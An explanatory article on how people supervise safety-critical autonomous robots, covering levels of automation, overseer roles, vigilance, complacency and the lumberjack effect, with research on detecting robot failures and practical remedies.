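# How people work with and oversee autonomous robots where safety is at stake

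## What does overseeing an autonomous robot involve?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts physically for some time without step-by-step human commands. These robots carry passengers on public roads, cut bone in operating theatres and move goods through warehouses. People still have work to do around all of them. An overseer is anyone who watches the robot and steps in when it needs help or goes wrong. Other people work next to the robot, repair it, ride in it, have surgery performed by it or walk past it. Engineers have studied the overseer's job since the 1960s, when they were trying to operate mechanical arms and vehicles in space and under the sea, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from that research.

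In one ordinary case, a robotaxi stops behind a delivery truck that is blocking its lane. It sends camera images to an office, with a question about whether it may pass on the other side of the road. A worker there looks at the images and chooses an answer from a short list, but the car still steers and brakes by itself. The question may be trivial, or it may concern a school bus, as it did in an incident in Austin, Texas.

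In an operating theatre, a robot arm mills a cavity in a patient's thigh bone so that an implant will fit. Before the operation, the surgeon used a scan to decide the cavity's size and position. While the robot cuts, the surgeon watches the cutter and a screen that shows how much bone is left to remove, and keeps a stop button within reach.

A factory worker opens a gate in the fence around a welding robot to free a jammed part. A switch on the gate stops the arm. For the next two minutes, the worker's safety depends on the switch keeping the arm still and on nobody restarting the line from outside.

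### Supervisory control

Researchers described the surgeon's kind of role first. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, studied it for decades under the name supervisory control. A human sets goals, monitors the machine and occasionally intervenes, while the machine runs the control loop, which is the cycle of measuring where something is, comparing that with where it should be, and correcting the difference. The milling robot repeats this cycle many times a second without the surgeon's involvement.

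Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* compares supervisory control of a robot to a boss directing a subordinate. The person gives the robot goals, constraints, plans and orders, and receives reports of progress and difficulties, with raw sensor data on request. Unlike in direct control, the person does not command each movement. The robot may be in the same room or far away.

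The idea began as a way to work around signal delay. A radio signal takes more than two seconds to reach the Moon and come back, so an operator who steers a lunar machine by its camera always reacts to an old picture. Operators coped by making one small move at a time and waiting for the picture to catch up. If the machine can keep its grip and stop at obstacles by itself, the delay only slows the exchange of instructions. Sheridan notes that the method also helps when there is no delay, because an arm that is about to drop something must react faster than a distant person can.

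Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five functions, which follow one another in time: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn.

Planning means choosing what the robot should achieve and within what limits. The surgeon does this when choosing an implant and deciding where it will sit. Teaching means turning the plan into instructions that the machine can run. In the late 1970s Sheridan's laboratory was developing a system in which an operator could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut. The operator placed the gripper on the nut, recorded the position and a half turn, and then added a test. The arm would pull outwards, and if it met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm would turn it again. After that, the operator could start the whole routine with one button.

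Monitoring means comparing what the robot is doing with what the plan requires. Intervening ranges from a small correction to an emergency stop, and includes taking over the task by hand. Afterwards, the supervisor learns from what went well or badly to make a better plan for the next case. The time available for each function differs greatly. For example, a surgeon may plan days ahead, watch for twenty minutes, and have less than a second to stop a bad cut.

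In *Supervisory Control Systems*, a chapter for the US National Research Council, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) described supervisory jobs that carry very high responsibility but involve very little work. They expected more such jobs in military command, since the US Army alone then had 70 automated or computer-aided systems at the concept stage.

A person and a machine can trade control or share it. When they trade control, one hands the whole task to the other. An example is a takeover, in which control passes from the machine to a person during a task. When they share control, both work on the same task at the same time. With some bone-cutting robots, for example, the surgeon pushes the cutter by hand while the robot's arm resists any movement beyond the planned cavity.

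### Ten levels and four functions

Designers also needed a way to state how much they had left to the machine. The best-known answer comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. Their scale has ten levels. In the form that later papers made standard, it runs roughly as follows:

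1. The computer gives no help. The person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
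8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for safety. At level 5 the robot acts only once the person approves, so work stops if the overseer is distracted or away. At level 6 the robot goes ahead if the overseer doesn't respond. Two products can have identical screens and differ only in this respect. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of an action only after it has begun and can at best limit the consequences.

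An obvious weakness of the scale is that it measures autonomy along a single dimension. It treats any increase in the robot's control as a decrease in the person's, and it gives one number to a robot that may be very good at perceiving its surroundings but barely able to make decisions. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree. The model was meant to give designers an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that this choice matters because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

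The milling robot shows how the division works. To acquire information, a camera tracks markers on the patient's bone, and sensors in the arm measure the cutter's position. The surgeon also touches several points on the bone with a probe so that the system can line up the earlier scan with the real bone. For analysis, software matches those points to the scan and calculates where the cutter is relative to the planned cavity, and the surgeon can check the match. The surgeon does most of the deciding. Software may propose an implant size and position, which the surgeon accepts or changes, and this is about level 4 or 5 on the older scale. The robot does almost all of the acting, following its cutting path while the surgeon watches.

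The example also shows how an error could go unnoticed. If a marker shifts on the bone, the cavity ends up in the wrong place even though the surgeon's plan is right and the arm follows it exactly. The error is in acquiring information, so a surgeon who checks only the plan and the cutter's motion will miss it. The surgeon controls the decision, but saying that "the surgeon is in control" of the whole operation would be misleading.

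A robotaxi and its remote worker divide the four functions differently. In normal driving, the car performs all four. When it stops and sends its question, it keeps sensing, and the remote worker supplies the one missing function, either analysis ("the truck is parked, not queuing") or a decision ("go round it"). The car then does the driving, and within a few seconds it is performing all four functions again.

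Other researchers had reached a similar position by considering the operator. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) objected to the older practice of giving each task either to the human or to the machine. It explored intermediate levels of automation, arguing that operators who keep doing part of the work will understand it better.

### Two scales that share their numbers

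Manufacturers and regulators rarely use the ten-level scale. For road vehicles, they use the six levels of J3016, first published in 2014 by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. For surgery, the roboticist Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a six-level scale in 2017. Both scales run from 0 to 5 and have similar labels, but a level on one does not correspond to the same-numbered level on the other.

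| Level | Road vehicles (SAE J3016) | Surgical robots (2017 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation. The driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or a moment of emergency braking. | No autonomy. The robot copies the surgeon's hand movements, perhaps on a smaller scale. |
| 1 | Driver assistance. The system either steers or controls speed. The driver does the rest. | Robot assistance. The surgeon controls the tool continuously, and the robot guides or limits its motion. |
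| 2 | Partial automation. The system steers and controls speed. The driver watches the road throughout and corrects at once. | Task autonomy. The surgeon starts a defined task, such as a row of stitches. The robot performs it while the surgeon watches. |
| 3 | Conditional automation. The system does all the driving within set conditions. The person in the seat need not watch, but must take over on request. | Conditional autonomy. The robot works out ways to do a task. The surgeon selects or approves one, and the robot performs it without close watching. |
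| 4 | High automation. The system does all the driving within set conditions, and stops safely by itself if it cannot continue. | High autonomy. The robot makes medical decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor. |
| 5 | Full automation. As level 4, but wherever a human driver could drive. | Full autonomy. The robot performs a whole operation with no human. |

Road vehicles at level 3 and above have an automated driving system (ADS), SAE's term for hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions. A level 4 vehicle must be able to reach the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, by itself.

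The road and surgical scales differ most at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, a car signals for a driver to take over when it reaches its limits, while a surgical robot needs a surgeon earlier, to approve a plan. A level 4 taxi can carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but a level 4 surgical robot by definition has a doctor supervising it. Someone who knows the road scale might therefore think a "level 4" surgical robot operates without a surgeon, which happens only at level 5.

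The two scales sort machines by different things. J3016 sorts vehicles by who drives and who deals with a failure. Driving is one continuous activity, so a vehicle that takes it over must perform all four functions at once, and the remaining question is who responds when it fails. The surgical scale mostly tracks the third function, deciding. At the lowest level, the robot chooses nothing about what happens to the patient. At higher levels, it chooses the details of a single task, then the strategy for that task, and finally the treatment.

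Popular summaries further blur the distinctions between levels on the road scale. The Institute for the Future (IFTF), a think tank that used the six levels to discuss how people work with machines, describes level 3 as a stage at which human oversight is necessary. Under J3016, the driver must watch constantly at level 2. At level 3 the person may look away but must be ready to take over again, a duty that is arguably harder to describe to a customer.

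No surgical robot has reached level 5, according to the review *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* by Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026; not the Yang of the 2017 scale). The commercial systems that have some autonomy work at the lower levels. The review's discussion of stroke treatment also shows why a whole operation should not be given a single level. To treat some strokes, doctors insert a catheter into a blood vessel, steer it to the large artery above the heart and on into the brain, and pull out the clot. Yang and colleagues would automate the steering first, because it is the hardest part, and leave entry into the vessel to local staff, who can do it well with modest training. A robot built this way would work at level 2 or 3 for some parts of the procedure and at level 0 for others.

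### The people around the robot

The levels describe the machine, so they leave out most of the people and cover little of what any one person can do. A level 4 taxi has no driver on board, but the people involved may include a remote assistant, a remote driver, passengers, a depot mechanic and pedestrians. Eight roles cover most cases, and they differ in what the person can see, what the person can change, and how much time there is.

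| Role | What the person can see | What the person can change | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct operator | The work itself or a camera view of it, sometimes with a sense of touch through the controls | Every movement | Continuous, down to fractions of a second |
| On-site monitor | The robot and its surroundings, plus a display of its plan or status | Pause, stop, correct or take over | Usually seconds, sometimes less |
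| Remote assistant | Camera images, a map and the vehicle's question | The information or advice that the vehicle receives | Seconds to minutes, often with the vehicle at a standstill |
| Remote driver | Video that arrives slightly late, without the feel of the road | Steering, speed and braking | Continuous, less the delay on the connection |
| Co-worker | The robot at close range, but often not its next move | Own position and pace; an emergency stop if one is near | A few seconds at most |
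| Maintenance worker | The inside of the machine, fault codes and logs | Power, parts, settings and software | Minutes or hours to prepare, almost none if the robot moves unexpectedly |
| Patient or passenger | A passenger sees the road and a screen; a patient under anaesthetic sees nothing | A passenger can ask for a stop or call for help; a patient can consent or refuse beforehand | Days before an operation; seconds or minutes on a journey |
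| Bystander | The outside of the robot and how it is moving | Only his or her own movements, perhaps a gesture | Whatever warning the robot's motion gives |

Remote assistants and remote drivers may work at similar desks and screens, but they have different control over the vehicle. In remote assistance, the vehicle controls its own steering and braking and treats what the person sends as information or advice, so an assistant who sees a cyclist appear may be unable to brake. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the person controls steering, speed and braking directly. Losing the connection therefore leaves a remotely driven vehicle without its driver, while an assisted vehicle loses advice but still controls its own steering and braking.

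Clinics divide the roles more finely than the table does. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots in clinical care, lists what each person around a medical robot contributes. The clinician defines the task, chooses how much autonomy to allow, judges whether the sensor data make medical sense, and accepts, revises or rejects the system's recommendations. Nurses and technicians position the patient, prepare the instruments and watch for discomfort, so they notice things the robot's sensors may miss. Wu and colleagues also count patients as collaborators, because a patient's consent, movement and tolerance determine whether a technically possible action is appropriate. This applies most to conscious patients, who can, for example, tell staff when a robot's ultrasound scan hurts.

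A role can also be divided between people in two places. In the stroke procedure, a specialist in a distant city might supervise the catheter while local staff stand beside the patient. The specialist knows what the catheter should be doing, but only the staff can reach the patient. In their 2026 review, Yang and colleagues therefore call for a system that pauses when it detects a fault, and for local staff trained in how and when to intervene.

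People change roles quickly, sometimes without noticing. The factory worker in the opening example was a co-worker until the gate opened, then a maintenance worker within reach of the arm for two minutes. A driver who was allowed to read at level 3 on the motorway becomes responsible for watching for cyclists when the car moves to level 2 at the exit, though the view through the windscreen changes very little.

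### Situation awareness and calibrated trust

A stop button only helps if the person overseeing the robot can tell when to press it. Two terms from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, describe what this requires.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The American engineer Mica Endsley defined these three parts, and a person can have the earlier ones without the later ones. For example, a remote assistant opens a robotaxi's request and sees flashing lights beyond a parked truck, which is the first part. The second is recognising that a fire crew is at work, and the third is expecting that someone may soon drag a hose across the gap the car is asking to use. A sharper camera helps mainly with the first part. The assistant also has no awareness of the scene until the request arrives, while a person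 monitoring on the spot has had the whole journey to develop it.

Calibrated trust means relying on a machine only as much as its reliability in the particular situation warrants. If a warehouse robot places its load correctly 99% of the time on dry floors and 80% of the time on wet ones, and one floor in ten is wet, its overall success rate is about 97%. An overseer who trusts it at that rate everywhere will check slightly too much on dry floors and far too little on wet ones. Overseers can also trust a machine too little. A nurse who stops a machine at every beep when it is working properly may prolong the patient's procedure.

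An overseer can adjust their trust to the situation only if something in it shows how reliable the robot is at that moment. Wu and colleagues therefore want clinical robots to display their confidence, intended action and fallback options. They also want the robots to call for different responses when confidence in an organ's outline on a scan is high and when confidence in a planned movement is low. This helps as long as the displayed confidence is accurate. If a robot still shows high confidence on a wet floor, where it is less reliable, the overseer has to notice the water without help from the display.

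## Why do people miss the failures of robots they supervise, and what helps?

Even a well-trained overseer who is trying hard can miss a wet floor or a wrong turn. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about the process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument also applies to robots because it depends on how a designer divides work between a machine and a person.

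### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. The designer automates every task he or she knows how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. Bainbridge calls what is left an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the operator often gets little support in doing them. The two that matter most for safety are checking that the machine is working correctly and taking over when it isn't.

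Taking over requires skills that operators used to practice in their routine work. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only watched for a long time may control the process like a beginner. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the process needs unusual actions and more skill than average.

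Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of overseers was relying on skills learned in manual work, which later generations would never acquire. Surgical trainees who watch a robot do the cutting may face the same problem.

The person taking over also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone called to an emergency doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

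Bainbridge thought checking the machine was the more serious problem, although it looks easier. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than a person, and then asks a person to confirm that those decisions are right. The person can't repeat the computer's reasoning as it happens, and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the original task, it is unclear how the person can recognise a bad decision.

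Operators whose machines almost never fail don't get the practice that comes from dealing with alarms every day, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. That spending could offset some of the savings a company expected when it bought a robot to reduce labour.

Bainbridge ran no experiment for *Ironies of Automation* and illustrated her argument with other people's findings. The paper also combines several problems, which researchers have since studied with varying success.

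### Loss of vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something rare. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, and in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. For two hours, an observer watched a pointer like a clock hand move in regular steps against a plain white background. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice as far, and the observer had to report it.

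Detection dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter about keeping tank crews alert, puts the initial fall in accuracy at about 10%. It adds that in many later experiments the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Bainbridge cited Mackworth when she wrote that nobody can watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour, but his results are less drastic. After half an hour, people still caught most of the signals, though they missed more than at the start.

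Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, which is a loss of sensitivity, or they may see as well as before but demand stronger evidence before reporting anything. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of this dispute. Some early researchers thought that reluctance to report explains most misses when events come slowly, and that lost sensitivity matters more when they come fast. Klein and Feltmate note that others have recently challenged the evidence for lost sensitivity, and they raise a simpler possibility, that the observer looks away or thinks about something else for part of the session.

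The right design change depends on why the overseer misses a fault. A sharper camera picture may help an overseer who cannot make out the fault, but it does little for one who sees something odd and decides it is probably nothing.

### Automation complacency

Complacency means checking a machine less carefully because it has usually been right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, forty people used a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

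For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability.

In a further test, where monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. Complacency therefore differs from the loss of vigilance in Mackworth's test, where people had nothing to do except watch. In the flight simulator, complacency appeared when other work competed for attention and the automated task seemed the safest to neglect. A warehouse overseer who also answers messages and fills in reports is in a similar position.

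*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, finds that both beginners and experts become complacent and concludes that simple practice does not overcome this. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

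### Loss of situation awareness

An overseer can be alert and suspicious of the robot and still not know what is going on. A person steering a vehicle has to keep track of its speed, position and surroundings, but a person supervising it can do without most of that information until they have to take over.

Whether people notice a robot's failures depends largely on what they do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, reports that drivers who did other tasks had poorer situation awareness with automation than when driving manually. The review covers adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, and highly automated driving. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the person in its driver's seat had been looking away from the road.

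Of 11 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation, five found that awareness got worse as automation increased, four found no difference, and two found an improvement. To measure awareness, some researchers paused the task and asked participants about the current state of the system, while others inferred poor awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice. These methods may not measure the same thing.

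### Loss of skill

The evidence for skill loss is mostly indirect. The plant studies that Bainbridge cites compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they show how much skill matters but not how quickly a skilled operator loses it by watching a machine.

Laboratory experiments on takeover don't settle this either. A participant who controls a system badly after an hour of automation has probably lost track of its state, or never learned the manual task well. To measure skill loss, researchers would need to test the same operators before and after months of supervision. The distinction matters because a warning and a few minutes to catch up can restore an operator's understanding of the situation but not a lost skill.

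### More automation and worse recovery

If these mechanisms are real, adding automation should help while the machine works and hurt when it fails. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that supports it. The degree of automation (DOA) rises when a machine does more of one of the four functions, from acquiring information to acting, or takes on a later one.

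The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, but −0.34, based on nine experiments, for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Situation awareness tended to fall as automation increased, with a score of −0.29. Workload also tended to fall, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

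The trade-off was sharpest between automation that only analyses information and automation that also selects an action. In six experiments that compared the two, the score for routine performance rose to +0.68, and the score for manual performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The second score is large, but only two of the six experiments appear to have measured that kind of recovery. A drop makes sense, since a person who still chooses the action has to think about the situation first.

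At least one study in this line of research involved robots. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm in routine and abnormal scenarios, with automation supporting different stages of the task. However, most participants in the 18 pooled experiments were students, and a student with an hour's practice may not respond to a failure as a professional would.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether more automation makes expert operators worse at handling failures. Crews in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator used a computerised procedure system with different degrees of automation. More automation did not make them handle failures worse, as the lumberjack model predicts it would, and their measured awareness improved. The researchers concluded that the model was of little use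 to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested the model properly. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. Good automation might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but this reveals little about how a crew copes when the automation gives wrong instructions. The awareness measure covered which readings mattered but not their current values. The study had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. The operators' own ratings did suggest that higher automation left them less involved.

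The objection about the valve is the strongest, and it applies directly to robots. A surgeon whose robot helps control unexpected bleeding is in a different position from one whose robot is cutting in the wrong place. The nuclear study provides evidence about the first kind of case, but the lumberjack effect concerns the second. The objection doesn't show that the effect holds for professionals, though, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still an open question.

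### What rare faults do to an overseer's judgement

Even an alert and skilled overseer faces a problem of arithmetic. Suppose that one robot decision in 10,000 is faulty. The overseer catches 90% of the faulty decisions and wrongly objects to only 1% of the sound ones. Over a million decisions, the numbers are as follows:

| | Overseer intervenes | Overseer does not intervene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
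| Faulty decisions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound decisions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 interventions (about 0.9%) are warranted, though the overseer is not careless. Sound decisions are so common that a small error rate on them produces far more needless interventions than there are faults to catch.

If the robot makes a decision every ten seconds, an overseer at a desk reviews 2,880 of them in an eight-hour shift. The overseer wrongly objects about 29 times a shift, while a real fault occurs only once every three or four shifts. Almost all the feedback they get is that the robot was right. Each needless stop may also annoy a passenger, delay an operation or prompt a call from a manager.

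A sensible person in this position becomes less willing to intervene, and so misses more faults. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, can be used to estimate how many more. It measures an observer's sensitivity by d′, the distance between how faulty and sound cases typically look, in standard deviations. With the usual bell-shaped curves, an overseer who catches 90% of faults and wrongly objects to 1% of sound decisions has a d′ of about 3.6, which is very good. If the overseer becomes stricter about what counts as a fault, and cuts wrong objections to 0.1% with the same sensitivity, the share of faults caught falls to about 70%. A much larger share of interventions is then warranted, about one in 15, but the overseer misses 30 of the 100 faults in a million decisions instead of 10.

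Experiments show the same tendency. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were rare, people reported a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that part of the decline in detection over a long watch may come from the same tendency, as people learn how rare the signals are.

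Whether the overseer should intervene depends on the stakes. In the original example, the overseer makes about 111 needless interventions for each warranted one. Intervening is worthwhile if the harm from an uncaught fault is more than 111 times the harm from a needless stop. A wrong cut near a nerve easily meets that test, while a box on the wrong shelf probably doesn't. An employer who wants overseers to stop a surgical robot on weak suspicion has to accept many needless stops without treating them as poor performance.

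A second check can help when there is time for one. Suppose another person, working from separate evidence, reviews each objection with the same error rates. That person would confirm objections to about 81 real faults and 100 sound decisions, so nearly half of the confirmed objections would be correct. However, the second reviewer would dismiss nine real faults that the first had caught, and the check would add some delay. The calculation doesn't hold if both people look at the same misleading screen.

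### Novices and experts in four simulated tunnels

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied when people step in. They recruited 27 staff and students at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and at Monash University. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of AI and robotics, and five were experienced. Each person supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems modelled on those from an underground robotics competition.

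The participants watched a map, the robot's planned path and its camera views. They could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later calculated how much of the tunnel the robot would have covered from there. For comparison, they also let the robot continue without intervention.

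Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to plain signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall. More experienced people waited longer, often because they knew the robot sometimes freed itself. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds for this reason.

Earlier intervention did not mean better results. The robot covered more ground after experienced and intermediate participants stepped in than after novices did or when it ran alone. Novices' help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone, and it sometimes reduced the area covered. Experienced participants tended to point the robot away from the obstacle. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage where it could get stuck.

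Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, experienced participants at 6.8, and intermediates at only 4.2. These ratings came from just 19 people.

The third tunnel is the most relevant to missed failures. The robot kept moving without serious trouble until late in the run, when it went back along a tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Overall, the robot did better alone in that tunnel than with human help. People could easily see that a robot was stuck, but far fewer recognised that a robot driving smoothly was going the wrong way. Bainbridge gave a similar warning in 1983, writing that automatic systems should fail obviously.

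The study's five experienced participants are too few to represent experts in general. The analysis also seems to treat the 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Participants knew that the robot might need help, and it did get into difficulty in every tunnel. The experiment can therefore show how people judge a robot in trouble, but not whether they would still be watching after thousands of uneventful runs.

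### Which remedies improve detection?

Mackworth found that urging his observers to be especially attentive had no effect, but Klein and Feltmate report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance. In another experiment they describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both missed targets and slow reactions. Noyes, in a short history of vigilance research, also lists shorter working periods as a remedy. Amphetamines also helped in the short term.

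These are improvements in detection itself, so the case for rotating overseers and giving them breaks is relatively strong. Feedback is harder to arrange outside a laboratory, because someone has to know which faults the overseer missed. An employer could plant artificial faults and reveal them afterwards. Bainbridge cautions against making the computer fail more often for this purpose, since operators would stop trusting the system. Planting faults in recorded cases instead of the live robot might avoid that problem.

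An alarm relieves the operator of watching for a rare event. Sound works well because people generally detect signals more reliably by ear than by eye over a long watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that giving the same signal both audibly and visually works better than either alone. But an alarm covers only the faults its designer anticipated, and somebody still has to notice if the alarm breaks. Bainbridge pointed out that too many flashing lights at once confuse the operator.

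The warning must also come early enough for the person to understand the situation. Putting a hand on the wheel takes much less time than working out why the car needs a person to take over, so a takeover time that ends at first contact with the controls can understate how long the person needs. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, say that in a crisis people can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. They base this on published research, interviews and accident cases from several industries, so it is not a standard figure for drivers. At 108 km/h, a car travels 300 metres during a ten-second warning and 18 kilometres in ten minutes.

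Bainbridge advised designing around the time available. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop by itself. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong. If a dangerous failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if that response can't be made reliable and the possible harm is unacceptable, the system should not be built. In intermediate cases, a person can gain time with a few actions practised until they need no thought. A level 3 car on a motorway is an intermediate case, because its driver may have been reading and stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous.

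A robot can also ask for help before it fails. Most people in the tunnel study, especially novices, said they preferred this, but Jiang and colleagues did not test whether requests led to better interventions. The robot must also be able to detect that it is in difficulty. The robot in the third tunnel was not stuck, so a request triggered by getting stuck would have come too late or not at all. Explaining the robot's reasons might help the overseer catch up, although reading an explanation takes time.

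**Gaze monitoring.** A camera can check whether a driver or overseer is looking at the right place and sound an alert if not. Older laboratory work described in *Vigilance and Target Detection* gives some reason to expect this to help. When people watched a display they could not look away from, their visual detection became about as good as detection by ear. This support is indirect because the experiments prevented people from looking away, while gaze monitoring warns them after they have done so.

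It is also unclear how often people miss failures because they are looking away. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe mixed findings from earlier studies, some of which found that drivers glanced away from the road markedly more when partial automation was on. People can also look straight at something without taking it in. Bainbridge mentions operators who were made to write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, and who copied the numbers without noticing what they meant. A gaze monitor would have classed those operators as attentive. To show that such a monitor works, a study would have to count the failures people catch, because keeping their eyes on the road longer doesn't ensure that they catch more.

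**Active tasks.** Leaving part of the decision to a person has better support. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulated flying task in which people also had to monitor the system. With partial automation, the computer found and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster to the monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. This fits the finding that recovery suffers most when machines start selecting actions.

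The task has to be a real decision. If an overseer presses "approve" hundreds of times a day and the robot is almost always right, they will soon press it without thinking. Extra work can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance had this effect because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's answer too.

**Practice on failures.** Ordinary practice with a reliable robot mostly teaches people that it is reliable. Practice on failures may help more. In several experiments covered in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people trained with frequent signals did better in a later test than people trained with rare signals, whether the test signals were frequent or rare. They may simply have become more willing to report signals, but that could still help an overseer whose main problem is reluctance to report.

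None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis let participants practise handling automation failures beforehand, so people who had practised might recover better than those participants did. Simulators can provide that practice. Bainbridge thought that quite a primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast, accurate reactions need a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems as well as responses to known ones. She also suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in every shift to maintain their skill and their feel for the process, but she gave no test results for this.

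**Automation that changes with workload** does more when the person is busy and hands work back when things are quiet. Bainbridge listed help at busy times among the useful roles for a computer. Handing work back could counter boredom and loss of skill, but at each handover the person may misunderstand who is doing what.

In the 1993 complacency experiments, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability changed every ten minutes, which suggests that variation keeps them checking. This finding is of limited use, because employers would not make a robot less reliable at intervals to keep its supervisor alert. The experiments also did not test changing how much the automation did, or timing the changes to suit the person's workload. Jiang and colleagues propose robots that adjust their autonomy and requests for help to a person's expertise, which they would estimate from the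 person's behaviour. They have not yet tested such a robot, and their results suggest that it should not rely on how confident the person claims to be.

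## How do people work beside robots in factories and warehouses?

A robot that fails may hit a worker standing next to it, a danger that someone supervising it on a screen does not face. For decades, factories dealt with this danger by keeping people and robots apart. American car plants began using industrial robots in 1961, mostly inside fences or cages, and few of these machines could detect a person. *Working safely with robot workers* (Murashov, Hearl and Howard, 2016) still described most industrial robots as "unaware of their surroundings".

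A fence protects workers only if they are outside it when the robot moves, but they have to go in to free jammed parts, clean sensors and adjust tools. Opening the gate usually trips a switch that stops the robot. For these jobs, safety rules also call for lockout and tagout, in which the worker disconnects the machine from its power, padlocks the power switch and attaches a warning tag so that nobody else can restart the machine by mistake. Production on the line stops during this work.

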